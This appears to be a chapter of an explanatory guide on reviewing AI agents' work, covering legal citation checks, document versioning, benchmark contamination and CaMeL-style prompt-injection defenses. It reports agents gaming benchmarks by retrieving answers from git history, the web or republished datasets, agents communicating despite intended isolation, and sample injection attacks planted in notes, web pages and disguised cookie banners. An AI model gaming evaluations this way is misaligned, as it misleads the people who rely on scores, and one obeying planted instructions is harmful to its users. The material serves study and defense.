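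A model may also choose the nearest available source when the right one is missing. Demir tested this with 5,314 multiple-choice questions, each showing an excerpt from a court opinion that cites another case. The model had to pick the summary that matched the cited case's holding. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct summary with a similar one from a different case, which made "none of these" the right answer. Six ordinary language models picked a summary in 38% to 86% of those questions. Choosing at random among the six options would have meant picking a summary 83% of the time.

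The models had to choose from a short list and ran on low reasoning settings, so a research tool could do better. However, the experiment shows why a library doesn't by itself produce cautious answers. The software limits what the model can read, but the model still has to recognise when nothing it has read answers the question.

### Which version the agent read

Libraries change, so a reviewer who opens a citation later may see a different text from the one the agent used. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a company's risk policy. Six months later, an auditor finds that the company had replaced that policy a year before the approval. The library held both versions, the search returned the old one, and no record shows which version the agent read.

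The ContextNest system keeps every version of a document with its author and date, but agents can read only versions that someone has approved and published. It also computes a digital fingerprint for each version and links the fingerprints in a chain, so a reviewer can detect later tampering. Whenever an agent reads a document, the system records which version it read. Agents can still use an ordinary search, but only over approved documents.

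The researchers tested this with 30 questions designed to bring up outdated documents. Answers passed 97% of the time with ContextNest and 90% to 93% with a keyword search over all versions, a difference of only one or two answers. The researchers were also testing their own system, and Sulpovar works for a company called PromptOwl.

Their second experiment, which is more useful for reviewers, repeated 50 searches over 1,060 artificial documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time, but a common method of searching by meaning returned different sets for 80% of the searches. On average, two of its result lists for the same search shared 61% of the documents that appeared in either. Rerunning a question therefore may not reveal what the agent read the first time, so the software has to record it during the task.

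A version record would help with a case like Colorado's, because it lets a reviewer distinguish an answer that was wrong from one that was right in June but out of date in July. It helps less with court decisions, because their text doesn't change when a later court overrules them. After the US Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022, a reviewer who opened the version of the opinion that the agent had read would see nothing wrong with it. To catch the problem, the reviewer would need a separate record of how later courts have treated the case, such as the flags that Westlaw adds.

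### How much reading remains

With a closed library, a lawyer can usually confirm within seconds that a cited case exists. The lawyer still has to read the case to see whether it supports the claim, and then check whether a later court has overruled it. Long answers add to this work because the lawyer has to check every statement separately. In the 2024 tests, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

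A second model can do some of the reading. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting the best ordinary model's answer only when a decision model agreed, and having a person review the other answers, halved the number of wrong citations. But the most cautious decision model chose "none of these" for 26% of the questions that did have a correct summary, so a team using it would spend time checking citations that were fine.

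This method only works for citations that a tool has produced. If the deciding case is missing from the library, two models can give the same wrong one, and the lawyer has to search elsewhere to discover the error.

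## Benchmark runs in which the agent could reach the answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Companies use the scores to choose between models, so someone has to decide whether to accept or reject a score. In some runs, the agent could read the answers, whereas a legal research tool can go wrong because its library is missing the deciding case.

### Why correct answers are not enough

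Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one who worked out every answer and one who had seen the answer key. Marking the exams again wouldn't show which student had seen the key.

Suppose an agent can solve a share p of the tasks by itself and finds the answers to a share q of the rest. If looking things up never spoils a correct answer, its score is

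s = p + (1 − p)q.

An agent can score 87% on a benchmark by solving 87% of the tasks and looking up nothing. It can also get that score by solving 73% and finding the answers to about half of the rest, or by solving none and looking up 87% of the answers. A reader who doesn't know how often the agent looked up answers can conclude only that it can solve at most 87% of the tasks. The score is then almost useless for predicting how the agent would do on a new problem with no published answer.

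In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, call this problem "solution contamination". Here "contamination" means that answers leaked, not that one task's leftovers harmed another. They distinguish it from grader gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. Both count as cheating even if the agent breaks no explicit rule, because the score is still misleading.

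### Coding tasks that came with the later fix

SWE-bench tasks come from real bugs that programmers have since fixed. The agent gets a copy of the project from before the fix and has to write its own fix. But a Git repository can store later versions alongside earlier ones, so restoring the older files doesn't remove the original fix from the history. In September 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a subset screened by humans, discovered that agents were searching this history for information about later versions of the project. NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, cites the discovery in its guidance on evaluations. As with Codex, each task started from a fresh copy that excluded other tasks' work, but that copy could still contain the fix.

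Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a later audit by Cursor, which sells a coding agent. Cursor had a model examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, without telling it which runs had passed. Opus 4.8 took the fix from the project's history in 9% of runs and found it on the public web in 57%. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed the later history from their copies of the projects, but Cursor was using older copies.

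Cursor then removed the history, blocked the web except for sites that supply software packages, and ran the tests again.

| Benchmark | Agent | Open access | Closed access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
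| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 2.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access and 4.5 points lower with closed access. A company choosing between them on the open-access scores would have picked the model that solved fewer problems by itself.

Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, which suggests this effect is small, although newer models may also use the web more for legitimate purposes. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable, but its own model had the largest drop in the study.

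Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found the same problem while repairing SWE-bench Pro. A leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts most public code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. They also describe another team's repair, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while 15 failures became passes. Those 15 changes are probably mostly due to chance, and they show that some results will change in any rerun.

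Closing only one route to the answers may achieve little. The AI company Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that after it removed the fixes from its local copies of the projects, an agent looked on GitHub for the project and its solution.

### Test questions that someone had republished

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested three Perplexity agents that are supposed to search the web. They used three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. Other people had uploaded copies, including the answers, to Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The official copies of HLE and GPQA required permission to open, but the uploaded copies didn't.

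The researchers logged every source the agents retrieved and searched the web addresses for mentions of Hugging Face and the benchmark's name. The agents' written reasoning also revealed some cases of agents reaching the answers. In one, the agent found the published answer and used it instead of the result it had calculated.

| Benchmark | Runs per agent | Runs that retrieved a copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
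| HLE | 2,500 | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA (each question asked four times) | 1,792 | 1.9% to 4.2% |

On HLE, one agent's accuracy was over 10 points higher on the affected questions than on the others, and another's was about 20 points higher. The affected questions could have been easier, so the researchers repeated them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole HLE score is only about half a point (0.034 × 15). However, the researchers note that only 2.2 points separated two of OpenAI's models on the same test.

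The true number of affected runs may be higher, because the search for them missed copies on other sites. Turning off web search cut one agent's HLE score by about two thirds, far more than blocking Hugging Face did, so most of the benefit of searching came from other sites. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release also lowered the scores, which suggests that some later pages contained answers or discussed the questions. But the date filter relied on incomplete records, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from legitimate research.

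### Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp scores

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find information on the web, so its users can't turn off web access. In 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores it had published for two Claude models after a better detection method found answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. The corrections link to an Anthropic post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test.

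Anthropic's corrections for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's corrections for Sonnet 4.6 handled the runs with one agent differently from those with several:

| Model and set-up | Newly flagged | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran them, 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
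| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran them, 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Judging by the size of the corrections, the test had roughly 1,270 questions, so the 11 flagged answers are less than 1% of the total. Marking all 11 wrong for Opus 4.6 would have lowered its score to about 85.9%, compared with 86.6% after the reruns. But that would have penalized the agent for 8 answers it could have found properly.

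Anthropic's original method missed all 12 of the flagged single-agent answers. The company rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up for each model, so its other single-agent scores may contain similar errors. When a check finds few problems, readers also need to know how many it tends to miss.

A model can start looking for a benchmark's answers without recognising the benchmark. In one of Cursor's tests, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 and couldn't, because the installed program was newer than the fix. The agent inferred from this mismatch that someone had already solved the problem, and began searching for the solution.

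### How many answers the agents needed to look up

It would be a mistake to subtract every looked-up answer from a score. Agents often look up answers to problems they could have solved:

| Looked-up answers | Number | Still correct with access closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One leading model on SWE-bench Pro (Dan and colleagues) | 351 | 237 (68%) |
| Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, several agents | 11 | 8 (73%) |
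| Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, several agents | 11 | 5 (45%) |

Cursor's figures fit this pattern too. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, or about 400 tasks, but closing access to the fixes lowered its score by only about 100 tasks. If that change affected no other tasks, the model could have solved about three quarters of the 400 without retrieving the fix.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The share of looked-up answers that an agent needed varies so much that finding it requires rerunning the affected tasks.

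### Sources a task needs and sources that contain its answer

An agent being tested on fixing a bug needs the project's current code but not the later fix, which can invalidate the test if the agent uses it. Testers can easily block access to the fix if they know where it is. In real work, a programmer who finds that someone has already fixed the bug should normally use that fix.

For *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built 15 tasks around this distinction. Each came with a short document of made-up conventions, such as dividing by 235 instead of 240, but no complete solution. The agent couldn't have known these conventions from its training. Given identical instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of its runs with the document and none without it. The researchers also looked for conventions that had leaked into the instructions or other files, but they had automated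 checks for only nine of the tasks. The test shows whether an agent can apply the rules it receives, which is only part of most jobs.

Web research is much harder to test this way, because the answer has to be on the web for the agent to find it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested Valyu, an agent that appears to search selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. It retrieved no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. The article an agent needs to answer such a question may also state the conclusion, and a filter that blocks whole pages can't hide the conclusion without hiding the rest of the article.

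Han and colleagues count a source as search-time contamination only if it derives from the test itself, as a republished copy of HLE does. Their definition excludes a bug fix that existed before anyone turned it into a test, and exam questions that were already on study websites when researchers collected them.

Angulo and colleagues instead consider whether access lets the agent get its score without using the ability the score is meant to measure. This criterion covers more cases, but the tester has to specify the ability first. For example, opening the right paper is success in a test of finding medical papers, but in a test of interpreting a study's data, reading the authors' conclusion reveals the answer.

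The choice also affects how large the problem appears. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 HLE questions. The estimate seems to come from comparing questions whose search results included benchmark-related sites with questions whose results didn't. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, so those answers can account for at most 2 percentage points. The rest of the difference may come from weaker hints, or from one group of questions being easier.

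### What the remedies cost

**Removing history.** Programmers use a project's history to find out why the code looks as it does. Cursor replaced the entire history with a single starting version, so its agents lost that information. SWE-bench's maintainers removed only the later versions, which loses much less realism. However, as Cursor's own tests show, people who have already downloaded the old copies must replace them.

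Dan and colleagues let the agent contact only the server that runs the model. This restriction is easy to describe and check, but it also cuts off the online documentation that programmers normally have. Blocking only a list of forbidden sites is more realistic, but it misses copies of the answers on sites not yet listed. Anthropic had to update its list of blocked sites before rerunning the BrowseComp questions.

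Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing research agents by having them all search the same fixed collection of documents. This would make comparisons fairer, but the test would no longer measure how well an agent handles the open web. Someone would also have to check the collection for answers to the test questions, as Valyu's result on PubMedQA shows.

Blocking an agent's access to the answers doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Under Dan and colleagues' restrictions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised SWE-bench Pro tasks. The restrictions rule out a web search as the explanation, but the model could still have remembered the published fixes. The same problem arises when an agent claims a scientific discovery (see "Research divided among agents with separate contexts").

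Keeping a benchmark's questions private can preserve realism, because the agent can still use the web and the project's history as it would at work. But Angulo and colleagues point out that secrecy alone prevents only one form of contamination, the questions themselves getting into the training data. An agent may still have trained on the documents a private question is based on, or find them during the test.

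Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and outside audits of the same tasks had also found many faults. If the tasks had been private, users would have had to trust the owner to find the faults.

Inspecting logs keeps the test realistic because the agent has its normal access, but it takes a lot of work. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the agency had too many records for people to read, so it used language models to search them. It found solution contamination in at least 0.1% of logged runs on SWE-bench Verified and at least 0.3% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles. Cursor's much higher figures came from a different benchmark and a model that looked up fixes unusually often.

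Automated reviewers also miss cases. On one medical benchmark, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the leaked answers that people had identified. Outsiders often can't inspect the logs, because commercial research agents usually show their sources but not their full search history. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's review of its own records. The company removed the leaked history from the affected benchmarks, had a model review every run behind its published scores, and added manual review. Poolside reports no significant cheating.

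Reviewers can recognise a copied solution more easily if they have the official one. But publishing it gives agents another place to find it, so NIST suggests that benchmark developers consider releasing solutions only on request.

Rerunning an affected task shows whether the agent can succeed without the leaked answer, but it costs money and some results will change by chance. Rerunning only the suspicious successes can lower a score but never raise it. Repeating each affected task several times would give a fairer estimate, and rerunning the whole benchmark with access to the answers blocked would also account for lookups that the detector missed.

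Because an agent finds these answers during a particular run, the benchmark's developers can't guarantee that someone else's score was obtained without them. Whoever publishes the score has to report what the agent could reach and how they checked. Angulo and colleagues found that only one of 21 relevant documents fully reported this. Their count is approximate because their two coders often disagreed about when the requirement applied.

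Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another were communicating during tests in July 2026, so testers have to verify isolation. For a closed benchmark, they can first try to open the known answers from inside the environment before the agent begins. If the answers open, the environment isn't closed. Even if they don't, testers need to inspect the logs after the run, because the agent may try routes that the testers didn't.

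## An agent that plans before it reads untrusted data: CaMeL

Testers can keep an agent away from a benchmark's answers because it doesn't need them. But an agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers, so it can't be blocked from them. In an ordinary agent, every tool result enters the same working context and can change any later step.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how a computer runs programs. The operating system gives each running program its own memory. If a script runs three programs in a row, the third can't read the first one's memory, and data passes between them only through explicit channels such as files. The researchers examined four general-purpose assistants (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found no deliberate isolation policy in any of them. Material sometimes drops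 out when an agent summarises a long conversation, but only as a side effect. The study didn't cover coding agents, which usually run in more controlled environments.

A shared context can cause mistakes even without an attacker. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in a PDF could redirect the report to an attacker's repository. The agent could also mistake a table header for the repository's name and post the report in the wrong place.

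In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, an agent design in which the model that plans the steps never receives the data those steps process.

### From a request to a program

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system handles a request:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
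2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables. The planning model doesn't see these results.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything derived from the value inherits these labels.
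5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels. It allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the notes." The planning model might produce this program (simplified, with made-up function names):

```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
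address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, subject="The document you asked for",
           attachment=document)
```

When the program reaches its last line, the values have these labels:

| Value | Content | Where it came from | Trusted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The subject line | "The document you asked for" | The plan | Yes |
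| `notes` | The text of the notes | A file that colleagues can edit | No |
| `doc_name` | "Budget 2026" | `notes` | No |
| `address` | "bob@client.example" | `notes` | No |
| `document` | The budget | The drive, looked up by `doc_name` | No |

If the policy allows email only to trusted addresses, the interpreter stops at the last line and asks the user whether to send the budget to this address.

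Suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling the agent to email the whole drive to an outsider. The quarantined model may try to follow that instruction, but it has no tools, so it can only return a wrong document name or a wrong address. Willison proposed the two models in 2023 without the labels. If the quarantined model had returned the attacker's address in his design, the agent would have sent the budget there. CaMeL added the labels to prevent this.

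The user gets the same question if the notes contain Bob's old address by mistake, because that address is also labeled "untrusted", and so has a chance to notice the error. The policy doesn't check whether the document is the right one. If Bob asked for the final budget and the quarantined model picked the draft, Bob receives the draft unless another policy bars him from reading it.

### What untrusted text can and cannot change

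The planning model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, so the program doesn't depend on the data the agent reads. Changing that data can change which branches run, how often loops repeat, and which values the tools receive, but it cannot add a step that the program doesn't contain. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

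It is weaker than noninterference, which would require the agent to behave the same way whatever the notes contained. An agent that met that standard couldn't use an address from the notes.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the quality of what the quarantined model returns. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, the plan ensures that the agent reads the notes, summarises them and does nothing else. The summary may still leave out the main decision or repeat a false claim that someone planted. A reviewer has to check it against the notes, as they would with any other agent's summary.

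Labels could support a stronger promise about the values marked as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small formal language for programs like these, in which changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that counts as trusted. CaMeL's interpreter falls short of this, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, because it can miss influence that passes through a condition. Here is a made-up example:

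```python
recipient = "anna@firm.example"
if ask_quarantined("Has Anna left the firm?", notes) == "yes":
    recipient = "ben@firm.example"
```

If the answer is no, the second assignment never runs and `recipient` may keep its trusted label, even though the notes determined that Anna would get the message. A reviewer who built the dependency set from the labels would omit the notes.

### Reading the plan before the agent touches any data

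With CaMeL, a reviewer can read every possible step in advance and reject a bad plan before the agent has opened a file, whereas with most agents the reviewer learns which steps the agent took only afterward. The reviewer first checks whether the planned steps would do what the user wanted, and later checks whether the values that went through them were right.

The first part is manageable for office tasks. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark of such tasks, average 52 lines and about 5 tool calls. A programmer can read that in a few minutes. Someone who can't read Python would need a translation, which could contain mistakes.

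Software can do some of the reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert the plan into a diagram of all the paths the program could take, then check each path against written rules. One rule is

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every path". The rule says that whenever the agent sends a direct message, the recipient must come from a trusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a path on which this happens, and the planning model can use it to repair the plan. Because no tool has run yet, there is nothing to undo. (Cordon, by contrast, validates a task after the agent has done the work in a shadow copy.)

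Checking the whole plan can also reveal missing steps. For example, one rule for a computer-security team requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to detect a missing call. The researchers wrote seven rules and deliberately broke each one in a plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so this result mainly confirms that CaMeLoT's checker works.

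Some rules can't be checked this early because they depend on facts known only while the agent is working, such as who has access to a file. For this reason, CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. CaMeLoT also treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan.

### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings and 35 goals for an attacker, who plants instructions in the emails, web pages and files that the agent reads. The CaMeL paper claims that its approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later measurements by other groups support this claim with respect to attacks, but they also show that the approach makes the agent considerably less useful.

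Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on all 97 tasks, without any attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Setting | Tasks | Completed | Blocked | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 28 | 7 | 5 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 97 | 49 | 26 | 22 |

The "blocked" column may slightly overcount the tasks that a policy stopped. It includes 9 tasks that CaMeLoT completed and CaMeL didn't, and a policy stopped most of these, but perhaps not all.

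None of these runs contained an attack, so every block was a false alarm. If the software asked the user instead of refusing, the user would have to make a decision in about one harmless task in four. The rate varies widely between settings. Slack and banking tasks often take a recipient or an amount from a message or a bill, which is what the policies are meant to flag. In the 22 failures, the plan itself didn't accomplish the task, and a stronger planning model would probably do better. The researchers report no results for the same model without CaMeL, so the table doesn't show how many fewer tasks the model completes with it.

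Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks using a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent delegates work to two to four sub-agents. They used no policies, so the results show the effect of separate planning alone. They tested each model on 949 combinations of a task and an attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
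| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL can do little to improve the newest models' scores on the benchmark. GPT-5.5's score is already perfect, but it covers only the benchmark's attacks, and the researchers point out that large-scale tests with adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model tried. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks someone thought of, so a reviewer can rule out extra steps without estimating how easily an attack could mislead the model.

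The few attacks that got through CaMeL all worked the same way. In one task, the user asked the agent to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites, and one of the websites contained an instruction to send someone else a malicious link. The main agent's program pasted text derived from the website into its request to the Slack sub-agent. The sub-agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the malicious message to its plan. Both agents followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when the main agent passed it to the sub-agent.

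The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every request to a sub-agent into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool result, and a set of variables, which the sub-agent's planning model can't read. With this change, no attack succeeded. The same separation would help reviewers of any system with sub-agents, because a declared input is useful to them only if it can't also serve as an instruction.

### When the plan depends on data nobody has read

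The restriction reduces task completion more on harder work. Peters-Gill and colleagues also used AssetOpsBench, in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest.

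Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as data independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final answer, solves it whatever the data contain, and as data dependent otherwise. CaMeL can handle mild dependence, such as needing Bob's address, because the program can pass on a value that the planning model has never seen. It can't handle "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" unless the planning model foresees every kind of task on the list. An ordinary agent would read the list and then choose its tools.

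A less obvious problem is that the code to pick out the date of a calendar entry has to be written before anyone has seen how entries are formatted. The researchers therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output, which they consider a modest, one-time job.

Some failures on AssetOpsBench would be hard for a reviewer to spot. When a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The main agent's program had no step to check for this, so it answered a slightly different question. An ordinary agent might have noticed the mismatch, but might equally have ignored it. A reviewer who reads the plan before it runs can ask for a step that compares the dates in the data with the dates in the request.

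### FIDES: labels without a fixed plan

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, is more flexible than CaMeL but has a less complete plan. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, but the software labels all data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. The software puts a tool result into a hidden variable only if showing the result to the planning model would change the label of the model's context. The planning model can then pass the variable to another tool without looking inside, ask a quarantined model about it, or read it.

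If the planning model reads untrusted text, its whole context counts as untrusted from then on, and the policies forbid consequential actions such as emailing an outside address. An agent could therefore read the to-do list and decide what to do, but it might not be allowed to carry out every item. Asking the quarantined model is often better, because the software can restrict the form of the answer, for example to a yes or no, which could be wrong but can't contain an attacker's address.

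With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Without policies, practical attacks succeeded, and hiding the data lowered the completion rate by 6.3%. FIDES therefore relies on its policies for protection that CaMeL gets partly from its fixed plan.

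A reviewer of a FIDES agent has no complete plan to approve in advance. The labels still show whether untrusted data could have influenced an action, but the reviewer can judge the sequence of steps only while the agent is running or afterwards.

### Plans for a computer screen

CaMeL is difficult to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because what appears on the screen usually determines the next click. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a branch for each thing it expected to find, such as a login page or a cookie banner. A quarantined model then looked at the screen and chose between the branches.

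They report that this preserves up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, when the agent gets five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction, the agent with a fixed plan solved 62 within five attempts and 31 on the first.

CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as an unprotected agent on these tasks. FIDES reached a similar completion rate but used 29.6 times as many, because its planning model reread the entire history at every step. The difference should be smaller for short office tasks.

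The plans are also much harder to review. They average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan never runs. An attacker can also exploit a branch, such as one for closing cookie banners, by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner. This can make the agent click on the advertisement and open the attacker's website. Every action was in the plan, so someone who reviewed it beforehand would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers tried checking the screen with a second model and comparing the screen with the page's code, but their attacks got past both defenses.

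### Agents that keep data between requests

*SPA* (2026) extends the idea to agents that store results for later requests. Its plans include an explicit step for loading a stored item, and the planning model writes a note on the purpose of each tool step, using only trusted inputs. In the hospital case, a loading step would have shown the reviewer which stored record the agent used, though a trust label on a colleague's record probably wouldn't have alerted the reviewer to a problem.

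### Who writes the policies

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, deciding which addresses count as trusted, who may read which files and which actions need approval. Willison, who is otherwise enthusiastic about CaMeL, says he finds it hard enough to think through security policies himself and is nervous about any system that asks ordinary users to do so. He also worries that people who have to confirm too many actions will start saying yes to everything (see "Three Anthropic products with different limits on access").

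Debenedetti and colleagues concede both points. They list writing and maintaining policies as a weakness, say that CaMeL burdens users, and describe balancing security and convenience as a known difficulty. They don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Willison hopes for well-chosen default policies and a clear interface.

This problem arose in later research. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their experiments partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones. Without policies, the system keeps its guarantee about steps but no longer checks Bob's address.

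Zheng and colleagues suggest rules that specify which source may supply which detail, and such rules may be easier to write. For instance, the repository name may come only from the user's request, while the text of the report may come from the PDFs. Their prototype accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events they replayed from existing benchmarks. When they had it treat all sources as equally trusted, it wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They call the evaluation preliminary and haven't yet tested the prototype against live attacks.

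Microsoft has released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes further prototypes, including an experimental option in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and labels in the software that connects agents to GitHub. To set up labels for a new service, a developer has to describe the format of each tool's output, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write a policy or choose a standard one. To reduce this work, Microsoft suggests inferring cautious defaults from descriptions that many tools already have. For example, a tool that can destroy data might always require approval.

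Labels can also reduce the number of confirmations. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know them yet, has asked about them. After reading both messages, the agent may share what it writes only with people who were allowed to read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't let the agent send Marco the reply without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply without asking. When the software has to ask, it can show Alex which information Marco would see for the first time. That gives Alex something specific to check, which a bare request to approve the email would not.

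## Research divided among agents with separate contexts

CaMeL separates its two models so that untrusted text can't change the plan, but research systems separate their agents mainly because a broad question can involve more pages than one agent's context can hold. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Claude's Research feature divides such questions.

### One question, several contexts

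Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The system works roughly like this:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory. If its context grows beyond 200,000 tokens, the software cuts part of it off, and the plan could go with it.
2. The lead agent starts several sub-agents, typically three to five at once. Each gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
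3. Each sub-agent searches in its own context, judges what it finds and searches again.
4. The sub-agents return their findings, but not everything they read. The lead agent can then start more sub-agents.
5. When the lead agent has enough material, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find a passage for each claim.

Anthropic says that this system found the right board members, while a single agent searching one company after another did not. On Anthropic's internal research questions, Claude Opus 4 leading sub-agents that ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This gain is relative, so the score could have risen from 40% to 76%, for example, or from 10% to 19%.

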